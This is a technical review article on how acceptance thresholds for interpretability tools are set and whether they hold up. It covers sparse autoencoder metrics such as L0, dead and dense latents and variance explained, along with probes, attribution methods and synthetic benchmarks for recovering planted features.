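# Acceptance thresholds for interpretability tools: where they come from and whether they hold up

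## What is being accepted, and what a threshold claims

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers in its mechanistic branch, which looks inside the network, build tools that turn the numbers a model computes into something a person can read, such as a list of concepts, a yes-or-no reading for one property, or a diagram of the parts that produce a behaviour. Before relying on a tool, they compute one or more scores for it, usually with a rough idea of how high each score should be. An acceptance threshold is the score above which people treat the tool as good enough to use.

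The cut-offs are mostly informal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose an evaluation framework but caution that its thresholds "may lack theoretical grounding" and will need calibrating by experiment.

### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector called an activation, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, which later layers use. Any information a layer passes on about the text must be in its activations, so they are the natural place to look for it.

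Each number in the vector is a neuron, and most neurons stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that a single neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is, loosely, a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Under superposition, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that direction usually involves many neurons.

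Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

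The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a space has no more mutually perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so once features outnumber dimensions, some of their directions must overlap. One active feature then looks like faint activity in others. A network can tolerate this interference if features are rare, because few are active at once and a nonlinear step can filter out small spurious values. This account holds for the toy networks, but superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, partly because neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise without it.

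### Three kinds of tool

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary, is a small second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. It has an encoder and a decoder. In the form Bricken and colleagues used, with $x$ for the activation and $\hat{x}$ for its reconstruction:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

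The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix $W_e$, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $f$ has many more entries than $x$. Each entry belongs to one latent, the basic unit of a dictionary. A row of $W_e$ and a bias determine when the latent fires, and a column of $W_d$ gives its direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by how strongly its latent fired and adds up the results. In the run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the activations had 512 numbers and the dictionary had 4,096 latents.

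Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make this loss small over a set of activations $X$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\Big(\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1\Big)$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the firing strengths times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy its input and separate nothing. If $\lambda$ is too large, it copies badly. The penalty sums firing strengths instead of counting active latents because a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so it would give training no direction for adjusting the weights. Researchers also hold each column of $W_d$ at length one. Otherwise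 training could shrink every entry of $f$ and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without increasing sparsity. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents on each token.

Neither term of the loss refers to the model's features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts, and we must further assume that those parts match anything the model uses. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for dictionaries, describes an extreme case in which an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct perfectly and still provide no insight. Such a dictionary would be a lookup table. We therefore distinguish a latent, which is a unit of the dictionary, from a feature, which is the thing in the model that the latent ought to capture.

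The second tool, a probe, is simpler. A researcher collects activations from texts with known labels, say positive and negative reviews, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation $h$. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ turns the raw output into a prediction. High accuracy means that the property can be predicted from the activation, but the model may not use it, since an activation can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

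Attribution methods assign parts of an output to the inputs or internal components that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan et al., 2017) introduced integrated gradients, one of the best-known methods. It adds up the output's sensitivity to each input variable along a straight line from a blank baseline, such as a black image, to the real input. Another well-known method, activation patching, copies one component's activation from one run of the model into another run and measures how far the output shifts.

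Researchers also use such scores to look for a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The standard example is completing a repeated sequence, such as predicting C after A B C A B. Attention heads are components that move information between token positions. In a two-layer network built only from attention heads, two heads complete the sequence together. One writes each token's identity into the position after it, and the other uses this information to find the token that followed B earlier.

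### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can usually tell easily whether a machine learning method works by comparing its outputs with known answers on fresh data. Bricken and colleagues reported finding no satisfactory equivalent for dictionaries, so they relied on a mixture of checks that included reading latents by hand, watching how often latents fired, and measuring the reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such a test is missing because nobody has labels for a language model's internal features.

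More labelling effort would not fix this, because researchers have not settled what a correct label would be. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and committed to none. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" counts as one, which seems wrong. If a feature is any concept humans understand, the definition excludes anything a model has learned that people have not yet discovered, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular.

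The labels used to train probes describe the text, so they don't provide ground truth about the model. For attribution methods, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) runs into a circular problem. The metrics sometimes disagree, and testing them would require pairs of explanations where one is known to be better, but nobody can guarantee such a pair while the way to measure faithfulness is itself in dispute. Ground truth is available only when researchers plant it in synthetic data or toy networks, and it is uncertain how much those results carry over to other settings.

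There is no answer key for faithfulness, the degree to which a tool's account matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the account is to people. An account can easily be plausible without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would reflect nothing about how the model reached its answer. For the same reason, they exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an account was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the account.

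They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An interpretation is an approximation, so it will always differ from the model on some inputs, and every method would fail a strict standard. They ask instead for a way to judge whether a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice. That is reasonable, but it requires a cut-off, and a cut-off needs a stated purpose.

Every available metric is therefore a proxy, either a health metric or a functional test. A health metric is quick to compute and measures properties of a tool without trying it on a task. For dictionaries, the usual ones are the number of latents active per token, the share of latents that never fire, the share of variance the reconstruction reproduces, and how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A functional test measures how well the tool performs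 a task. For example, one SAEBench test changes latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, then checks whether it still says that Parisians speak French. Functional tests are closer to what users want, but they cover only the tasks their designers chose.

### What a threshold asserts

People who set an acceptance threshold name a score and a number, but they often don't say what meeting it justifies. Suppose a team accepts a probe for deception once it correctly classifies 95% of held-out examples. The team might take this to justify claiming that activations differ between honest and deceptive answers in similar texts, running the probe as an alarm on a deployed product, or claiming that the model relies on the probe's direction when it deceives. Held-out accuracy directly supports the claim about similar texts. Whether the alarm is justified also depends on how much real traffic differs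 from the test set and how many false alarms the operators will tolerate. Showing that the model relies on the direction requires intervening on the activations, which measuring accuracy doesn't involve.

A threshold can be read as an empirical generalisation that tools scoring above it are fit for the stated use, or at least that tolerably few of them are unfit. A tool that scores above the threshold but fails in that use is evidence against it. So is a good tool that the threshold would have rejected, although researchers seldom look for those.

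*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that when researchers set a numerical threshold before the analysis, a claim that misses it has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly weaken the claim afterward. Setting the threshold in advance guards against moving it later, but the threshold may still be on the wrong quantity. The paper excludes probe accuracy as a criterion, for example, because a powerful enough probe can score well through its own capacity.

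*Position* (2026), a position paper on causal claims, suggests that researchers often measure the wrong quantity. It lists metrics they report in support of such claims and the assumption each leaves untested. For example, a large effect from activation patching can travel through pathways that are dormant in normal operation, so it does not establish that the model ordinarily relies on the patched component. The paper's core audit covered ten deliberately chosen studies, coded by one person, so it shows that this gap between metric and claim exists across several lines of work but not how common it is. *Position* also argues, independently of the sample, that a score justifies a claim only to the extent that the score would have been different if the claim were false.

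### Where cut-offs come from

How much a threshold can bear depends a good deal on how the number arose. There are four usual origins.

- Somebody reported a value and others adopted it. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 300 integration steps as its reference for integrated gradients because the method's inventors had given 300 as the upper bound for convergence.
- A debugging habit hardened. Bricken and colleagues tracked how often each latent fired because they found it, "anecdotally", a decent guide for quick iteration.
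- The number is a numerical tolerance. Integrated gradients should add up exactly to the change in the model's output, so practitioners check that the gap is small.
- Somebody calibrated the value against a null baseline or a known truth. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze parts of a dictionary at random values and scored it beside fully trained ones, which gives a level that a tool ought to beat.

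How far an adopted value can be trusted depends on how closely the new setting resembles the old one. The 2021 paper checked, and found 128 steps sufficient for its own image classifier. A debugging habit can reveal that training went wrong, but not that it went right. A tolerance has an exact but narrow meaning. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that when a computer approximates the integral in integrated gradients by a sum, the gap equals the error of that approximation. A small gap therefore shows that the computer approximated the integral accurately. It would be just as small for a network with random weights, and it has no bearing on whether the attribution describes the model well. Of these origins, only calibration can show whether a tool has learned anything, provided the baseline is fair and the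 planted truth somewhat resembles a real model.

All of these thresholds are conventions among researchers. When Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that dictionaries have learned meaningful features, they mean only that a good score does not give other researchers enough reason to believe it, since "certify" has no official meaning in this field. No standards body appears to have set a cut-off for any of these scores, though the evidence for this is indirect. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no standardised system for auditing experiments and no widely enforced standards, but it covers research practice, not the catalogues of bodies such as ISO or NIST.

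## Is the dictionary sparse and in use?

Researchers first check how often a newly trained dictionary's latents fire. They want few latents active on any one token, because a person can read a list of twenty concepts but not a list of two thousand. They also want most latents to fire on something, because a latent that never fires takes up memory and describes nothing. For both checks, they run the model on a large sample of text and record which latents fire on which tokens.

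If latent $i$ fires on $n_i$ of the $N$ tokens in the sample, its density is $d_i = n_i/N$. A dead latent has a density of zero. L0, the average number of latents active on a token, is the sum of the densities:

$$L_0 = \sum_i d_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i$$

Very different dictionaries can therefore have the same L0. L0 is 50 if 50 latents fire on every token and the rest are dead, or if 50,000 latents each fire on one token in a thousand. A histogram of the densities distinguishes these cases.

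### Where the L0 range came from

Researchers largely choose L0. In designs that keep only the $k$ largest latents, $k$ sets it. In designs with a sparsity penalty, researchers adjust the penalty until L0 reaches the value they want. Hitting an L0 target shows only that the settings had their intended effect, so the target itself needs some other justification.

Bricken and colleagues tried to use information theory to identify the best dictionary. They hoped it would be the one that minimised the total information needed to describe the dictionary and the data together. They gave up this measure because it sometimes scored dictionaries with an L0 in the hundreds better than sparser ones that reconstructed less accurately, and it generally did not match how interpretable the latents seemed. Apparently they already regarded hundreds of active latents as too many, at least for a layer of 512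 neurons.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model, and reported an L0 below 300 for all of them. In *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, Burget compared this figure with a rule of thumb he had seen before, "20-100 for most models", but he gave no source for it. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made what they call a cursory search of Neuronpedia, a public library of dictionaries, and found that an L0 below 100 was still very common, even for large models.

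These numbers come from dictionaries that people trained and found readable. Nobody obtained them by varying L0 and checking the latents against a known ground truth, and one range is unlikely to suit both a 512-neuron layer and a production model.

### How many latents are dead depends on how long you wait

In the main run that Bricken and colleagues studied, 168 of the 4,096 latents (4.1%) were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded these from their analysis too, and counting them as dead raises the share to 11.2%.

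A latent's status depends on the sample as well as on the latent. If it fires independently on each token with probability $p$, the chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table gives this chance for three firing rates and three sample sizes.

| Latent fires on | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1 million | 37% | under 0.01% | practically 0% |
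| 1 token in 10 million | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 token in 100 million | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If Bricken and colleagues had used only a million tokens, we would expect at least 107 of their 292 rare latents to look dead as well, raising the dead share from 4.1% to at least 6.7%. Real text makes the problem worse because a latent's firings cluster within documents. A latent for Hebrew script may fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next thousand. Bricken and colleagues reduced this effect by taking only ten tokens from each text. A sample of the same size made of whole documents would cover far fewer topics, so more latents would look dead.

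Templeton and colleagues used a shorter window and counted a latent as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens. By that definition, about 2% of latents were dead in their dictionary of 1 million, 35% in the one of 4 million and 65% in the one of 34 million. We can't compare these percentages directly with the 4.1% above. Larger dictionaries also tend to pick up rarer features, so a fixed window is more likely to misclassify working latents as dead in the largest dictionary than in the smallest.

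Even taken at face value, a 65% dead share is a poor reason to reject a dictionary. The three dictionaries had roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, and the one with the highest dead share had by far the most. That dictionary also contained the Golden Gate Bridge latent, one of Templeton and colleagues' main examples of an interpretable latent. The dead share measures wasted computation, which matters a good deal to whoever pays for training, but it is much less informative about the live latents.

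### What the histogram adds

Bricken and colleagues plotted densities on a logarithmic scale and looked at how many latents the dictionary had recovered and how rare the rarest were. Many of their histograms had two humps. In one example, the left hump lay around one firing in 10 million tokens and the right around one in 100,000. They reported, anecdotally, that almost all latents in the right hump were interpretable and almost none in the left. When the humps overlapped, they could still separate the groups by also using each latent's bias and the match between its encoder and decoder directions.

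Bricken and colleagues concluded that the left hump, which they named the ultralow density cluster, was probably an artefact of training the dictionary. Longer training left more of these latents dead. They considered this an improvement, and wrote that ideally every latent would be either meaningful or completely dead. A limit on the share of dead latents would therefore count against a longer run for turning useless latents into dead ones.

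The dead count can be badly misleading, as a replication by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda shows. Bricken and colleagues published it alongside their own results. Nanda trained a dictionary on another one-layer model and found no dead latents. But more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Most of the dictionary therefore consisted of near-copies of one detector, which Nanda could not interpret. His cut-off for "rare" was a hundred times higher than the one Bricken and colleagues used, so his cluster of rare latents may not be the same phenomenon as theirs.

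### Bringing latents back to life

Researchers also intervene during training to keep latents from dying. Bricken and colleagues used a procedure called resampling:

1. At four points in the first 100,000 of a million training steps, they listed every latent that had not fired for 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activations.
2. They drew an input for each of these latents, favouring inputs that the dictionary currently reconstructed badly.
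3. They pointed the latent's direction at that input and gave it a weak encoder, so that at first it would fire only faintly and on similar inputs.

This resampling method gave more latents in the interpretable hump and a lower loss than leaving the dead latents alone or restarting them at random. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge. *My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs*, a post about dictionaries for a one-layer model, ranks resampling as the second most important trick, after the number of latents. The post judges tricks by L0 and loss recovered, but notes that these may not capture how interpretable or useful a dictionary is.

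Many later designs add a term to the loss that revives dead latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe two versions. One trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss, and the other applies a small penalty that pushes each dead latent towards firing. With either method, a low share of dead latents is weaker evidence that the dictionary is in use, because it is partly the result of training latents to fire. We still have to check whether the revived latents fire on anything coherent.

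### An L0 that is too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a low L0 can make nearly every latent wrong, whereas the common worry is that L0 may be too high. Papers that compare designs usually plot reconstruction error against L0, which implies that any sufficiently low L0 is acceptable and that lower is better at equal error.

They first used synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Their smallest example had five features at right angles to one another, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. One feature tended to occur together with each of the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. They then started a second dictionary at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each came to include some of the first. When the first feature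 instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, those latents contained a negative component of it. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

Negative mixing could be widespread in language, since most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter.

A case with two features shows why this happens. Suppose that features $f_1$ and $f_2$ have strength 1, that $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $P_1$, and that both occur together with probability $P_{12}$. The dictionary has two latents but may use only one per input. One latent points along $f_2$. The other points along the mixture $\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2$, rescaled to length one, so $\alpha = 1$ is the correct answer. As long as the mixed latent is the one that fires in both of these cases, the expected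 reconstruction error is

$$P_1\,\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2} \;+\; P_{12}\,\frac{(1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$$

The left-hand term is the error from mixing when $f_1$ occurs alone. The right-hand term is the error when both features occur and one latent has to represent both. With $P_1 = P_{12} = 0.4$, the correct latent has an expected error of 0.4, because it misses $f_2$ whenever both features occur. A mixture with $\alpha = 0.6$ has an expected error of about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that in such cases the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum, so training moves away from it regardless of its starting point.

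They repeated the experiment with 50 randomly correlated features, 11 of them active on average. At an L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered every feature. At 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed features together, plausibly because spare latents allow several equally accurate ways to rebuild the same activation. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for the most frequent features were the worst. This last dictionary still had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than the true features limited to the same L0 (4.88), so a researcher choosing between them by the usual plot of reconstruction against L0 would reject the true features.

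The damage was also hard to undo. When they started training at an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end, although the dictionary did find the right features when they started at 20 and gradually lowered L0 to 11.

### Finding the right L0

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect guide. If many latents have absorbed parts of the same features, their directions should overlap more than they otherwise would. The guide is the average overlap across all pairs of the $h$ latents, where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$:

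$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|$$

A researcher trains dictionaries at a range of L0 values and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. In a test with 50 synthetic features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the minimum stayed roughly there when the features were compressed into 40 dimensions, which forced their directions to overlap. When the dictionary had only 25 latents, the best L0 dropped to about 7.6, the average number of active features among the 25 most frequent. The right L0 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the model, which is another reason to distrust a universal L0 range.

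Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They checked the results against more than 100 sparse probing tasks, in which a classifier detects a labelled concept from a handful of latents. For both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probing performance peaked near the same L0. This value is at least twice the upper end of the old rule of thumb, and these models are much smaller than the commercial ones.

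This is good evidence that many dictionaries have too low an L0, but it doesn't establish 200 as the correct value. The Llama curve had a clear minimum, but one Gemma curve was nearly flat over a wide range that included its lowest point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore relied on the bend where the curve starts to rise steeply, which is a looser criterion than the minimum they had used on synthetic data. Good probing performance also shows only that the latents are useful for concepts people have labelled, not that they match the model's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only a few layers and assumed that features are single directions. They recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ as one signal among several, mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones.

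A real model may have no single correct L0. When a Gemma dictionary had an L0 of 750 rather than 200, some latents seemed cleaner and others seemed more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others. Designs that learn a separate firing threshold for each latent handle this better. At high L0, they lost much less probing performance than designs with one threshold for all latents.

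If these results carry over to larger models, the customary range errs in the more harmful direction. An upper limit of 100 or 300 excludes dictionaries with too many active latents, even though many latents in such dictionaries were still correct in the synthetic experiments, while a dictionary with an L0 of 20 passes without further checks.

### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Dense latents, at the far right of the histogram, fire on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on about half. They are separate from the hump of interpretable latents that Bricken and colleagues called the high density cluster, which fired on about one token in 100,000. Dense latents look like failures in a tool designed for sparsity, and it is hard to tell what they represent from the texts on which they fire. Some researchers have added penalties to the training loss to remove them.

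*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes the densest latents that recurred across several dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an early language model. One was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly towards the end of a text, and another was active on about 35% and fired more strongly towards the beginning. A third marked the first position, and a fourth responded to repetition. The ten densest latents often included two with nearly opposite directions, and the less dense of the two always seemed uninterpretable. The paper conjectures that such pairs are a symptom of failed optimisation, in which one latent cancels false activity in the other.

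Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model. They trained a dictionary on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the part of the activation space that its dense latents covered, and trained a new dictionary on what remained. The new dictionary contained almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the part covered by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new dictionary did contain dense latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

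In Nanda's replication, by contrast, when he trained a dictionary that had to avoid the ultra-rare cluster's shared direction, a new cluster formed along another one. The two experiments are not identical, but their results suggest that dense latents depend on particular content in the activations, while something in the training procedure helps produce the ultra-rare ones.

Sun and colleagues offer another explanation for the opposite pairs. A latent's activity cannot be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. They scored each latent on how close it came to having an exact opposite in both encoder and decoder, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9 out of 1. If one member of a pair existed to cancel the other, the two would have to fire together. In their examples from the middle layers,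 the active member instead tends to switch when the topic of the text changes, which fits their account better. The pairs in GPT-2 small could still work differently.

Sun and colleagues identified several functions of dense latents. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others, in the final layer, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another group affects how spread out the model's predictions are. Removing the direction of one such latent changed the spread much more than removing the directions of randomly chosen latents.

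For the pairs that follow the topic, Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one member or the other and asked a second language model which member's example texts the output resembled. For the eleven pairs that responded best, the second model was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text as the prompt, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents may mark whichever idea is current in a passage rather than have a fixed meaning.

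*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* claims somewhat more in its title than the experiments support. Deleting part of the activation space shows that something there causes dense latents, but each latent could still be a blend of several sparse features, or could divide up the space differently from the model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Most of their interpretation rests on one model.

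Still, the evidence is strong enough to count against a fixed limit on dense latents. Position in a sentence matters at every token, so a faithful dictionary would probably need some latents that fire very often. Dense latents also become more common in the last two layers of Gemma 2 2B, so a limit chosen on a middle layer could rule out a dictionary that represents those layers correctly. Someone who suspects that a particular group of dense latents is an artefact can repeat the deletion experiment on it, but this requires training another dictionary.

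## Does good reconstruction mean the right features?

A dictionary can have a sensible L0 and few dead latents and still copy activations badly, so researchers also measure how accurate the copy is. The usual score is variance explained. With $\bar{x}$ for the average activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over a sample of tokens, it is

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

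A perfect copy scores 1. A dictionary that outputs the average activation for every token scores 0, and a worse one can score below 0.

Templeton and colleagues reported that their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. They did not propose this figure as a standard. A universal standard would be hard to set, because the score varies with the model and the layer. Korznikov and colleagues trained one design, BatchTopK, with an L0 of 160 on three sets of activations. It explained 85% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, 89% in a later layer, and 81% in a layer of Llama-3-8B. With a cut-off of 85%, the same design would pass on both Gemma layers but fail on the Llama layer.

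A harder problem is that an accurate copy may not be made of the right parts.

### Two features and one latent

Suppose two features are at right angles, each with strength 1. On tokens where at least one fires, both fire 90% of the time and only one fires the other 10%. The dictionary has a single latent for the pair, pointing halfway between them.

When both features fire, the activation lies exactly along the latent, which reproduces its whole squared length of 2. When one fires alone, the squared length is 1 and the latent reproduces half of it. On average, the latent reproduces

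$$\frac{0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times 0.5}{0.9\times 2 + 0.1\times 1} = \frac{1.85}{1.90} \approx 97.4\%$$

of the squared length. Variance explained also subtracts the average activation, but this hardly matters if the pair is rare. If at least one of the two fires on 1% of tokens, the score is 97.3%.

Yet the latent matches neither feature. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. A researcher who switched off the latent to suppress one feature would suppress the other too. Even when both features fire in only half of the cases, the latent still reproduces 83% of the squared length.

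Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that too low an L0 can make a dictionary merge features. A penalty on firing strengths also encourages merging, because the merged latent's strength averages 1.34 on these tokens, while two separate latents that would reconstruct everything exactly have a total strength of 1.9.

### Why researchers expected it to work

The hope that reconstruction would find the right features came from experiments on artificial data. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from twice as many features as dimensions and trained dictionaries on them. The dictionaries found nearly all the true features when the sparsity penalty was in the right range. This slightly surprised the researchers, who had thought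 a dictionary might well reconstruct accurately while missing the true features. When the penalty was too low, however, dictionaries reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features poorly.

The post *Replication* (2023) reports that other researchers reproduced the toy result. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) cited the toy result and a mathematical proof as grounds for using the method on real models.

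Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) set out what such a proof requires in their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. The proof assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and that no two different combinations of $k$ features give the same activation. Given enough varied examples, any dictionary that also meets this uniqueness condition and reproduces each example exactly with $k$ latents must contain the true features, though their order and scale may differ.

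The theorem assumes $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples for a dictionary of $d$ latents with $k$ active at a time. With 16,384 latents and 64 active, that number has more than 360 digits. Far fewer examples can be enough in practice. In a toy test with 16 features, three of them active at a time, the formula gives 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues used 50,000, and the latents of a TopK dictionary, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true features. The bigger obstacle is that the theorem also assumes exact reconstruction. Real dictionaries leave 10% to 35% of the variance unexplained, so its guarantee doesn't cover them.

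### Planting 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder version of the 2022 experiment. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension instead of two. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 features with random strengths. They gave every dictionary the correct values, 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and counted the features that had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

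They tested TopK and three other designs. BatchTopK applies the same limit across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka trains nested parts of the dictionary, so the first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, and so must each larger group that includes them.

When all features fired equally often, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9%.

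A rough calculation suggests how a dictionary can reconstruct so much with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to any given activation will typically have a cosine of about 0.35 with it and capture about 12% of its squared length. If we chose 20 directions in turn, each the best match for what remained, only about 8% of the squared length would be left. A dictionary's encoder cannot search that thoroughly, but many wrong sets of directions can probably still reconstruct activations fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it strictly limits the number of active features on every token, which allows fewer such alternatives.

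They then made the firing rates uneven, as they are in real models. The most common features fired on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

The features fire independently and their strengths follow the same distribution, so each contributes to the variance roughly in proportion to how often it fires. Frequent features therefore dominate the score. From the stated range of firing rates, we calculate that the most frequent tenth of the features account for about 63% of all firings, and the rarest half for about 0.7%. A dictionary could omit 1,600 of the 3,200 features and lose less than 1% of the variance. As a result, using a latent to represent a rare feature can reduce the training loss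 less than using it to slightly improve the reconstruction of a common one.

Variance explained would barely change if a dictionary lacked a feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens, but someone looking for unusual behaviour might have built the dictionary to find that very feature.

### A larger test with two measures of truth

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations that are more like language. It plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to a hierarchy in which, for example, a feature for golden retrievers could fire only when the one for dogs did. The dictionaries have only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries presumably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

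Knowing the answer, they could score each dictionary in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether latents point in the right directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the set of pairs $M$ that gives the highest total, and averages the cosines:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} \big|\cos(w_j, d_i)\big|$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ and $d_i$ that of feature $i$. The other score, F1, measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings in which the feature is present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent catches, and

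$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A latent can score well on MCC but badly on F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features' strengths more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. MCC rose because strong firings made the directions easier to learn, while F1 fell because weak firings became hard to tell from interference.

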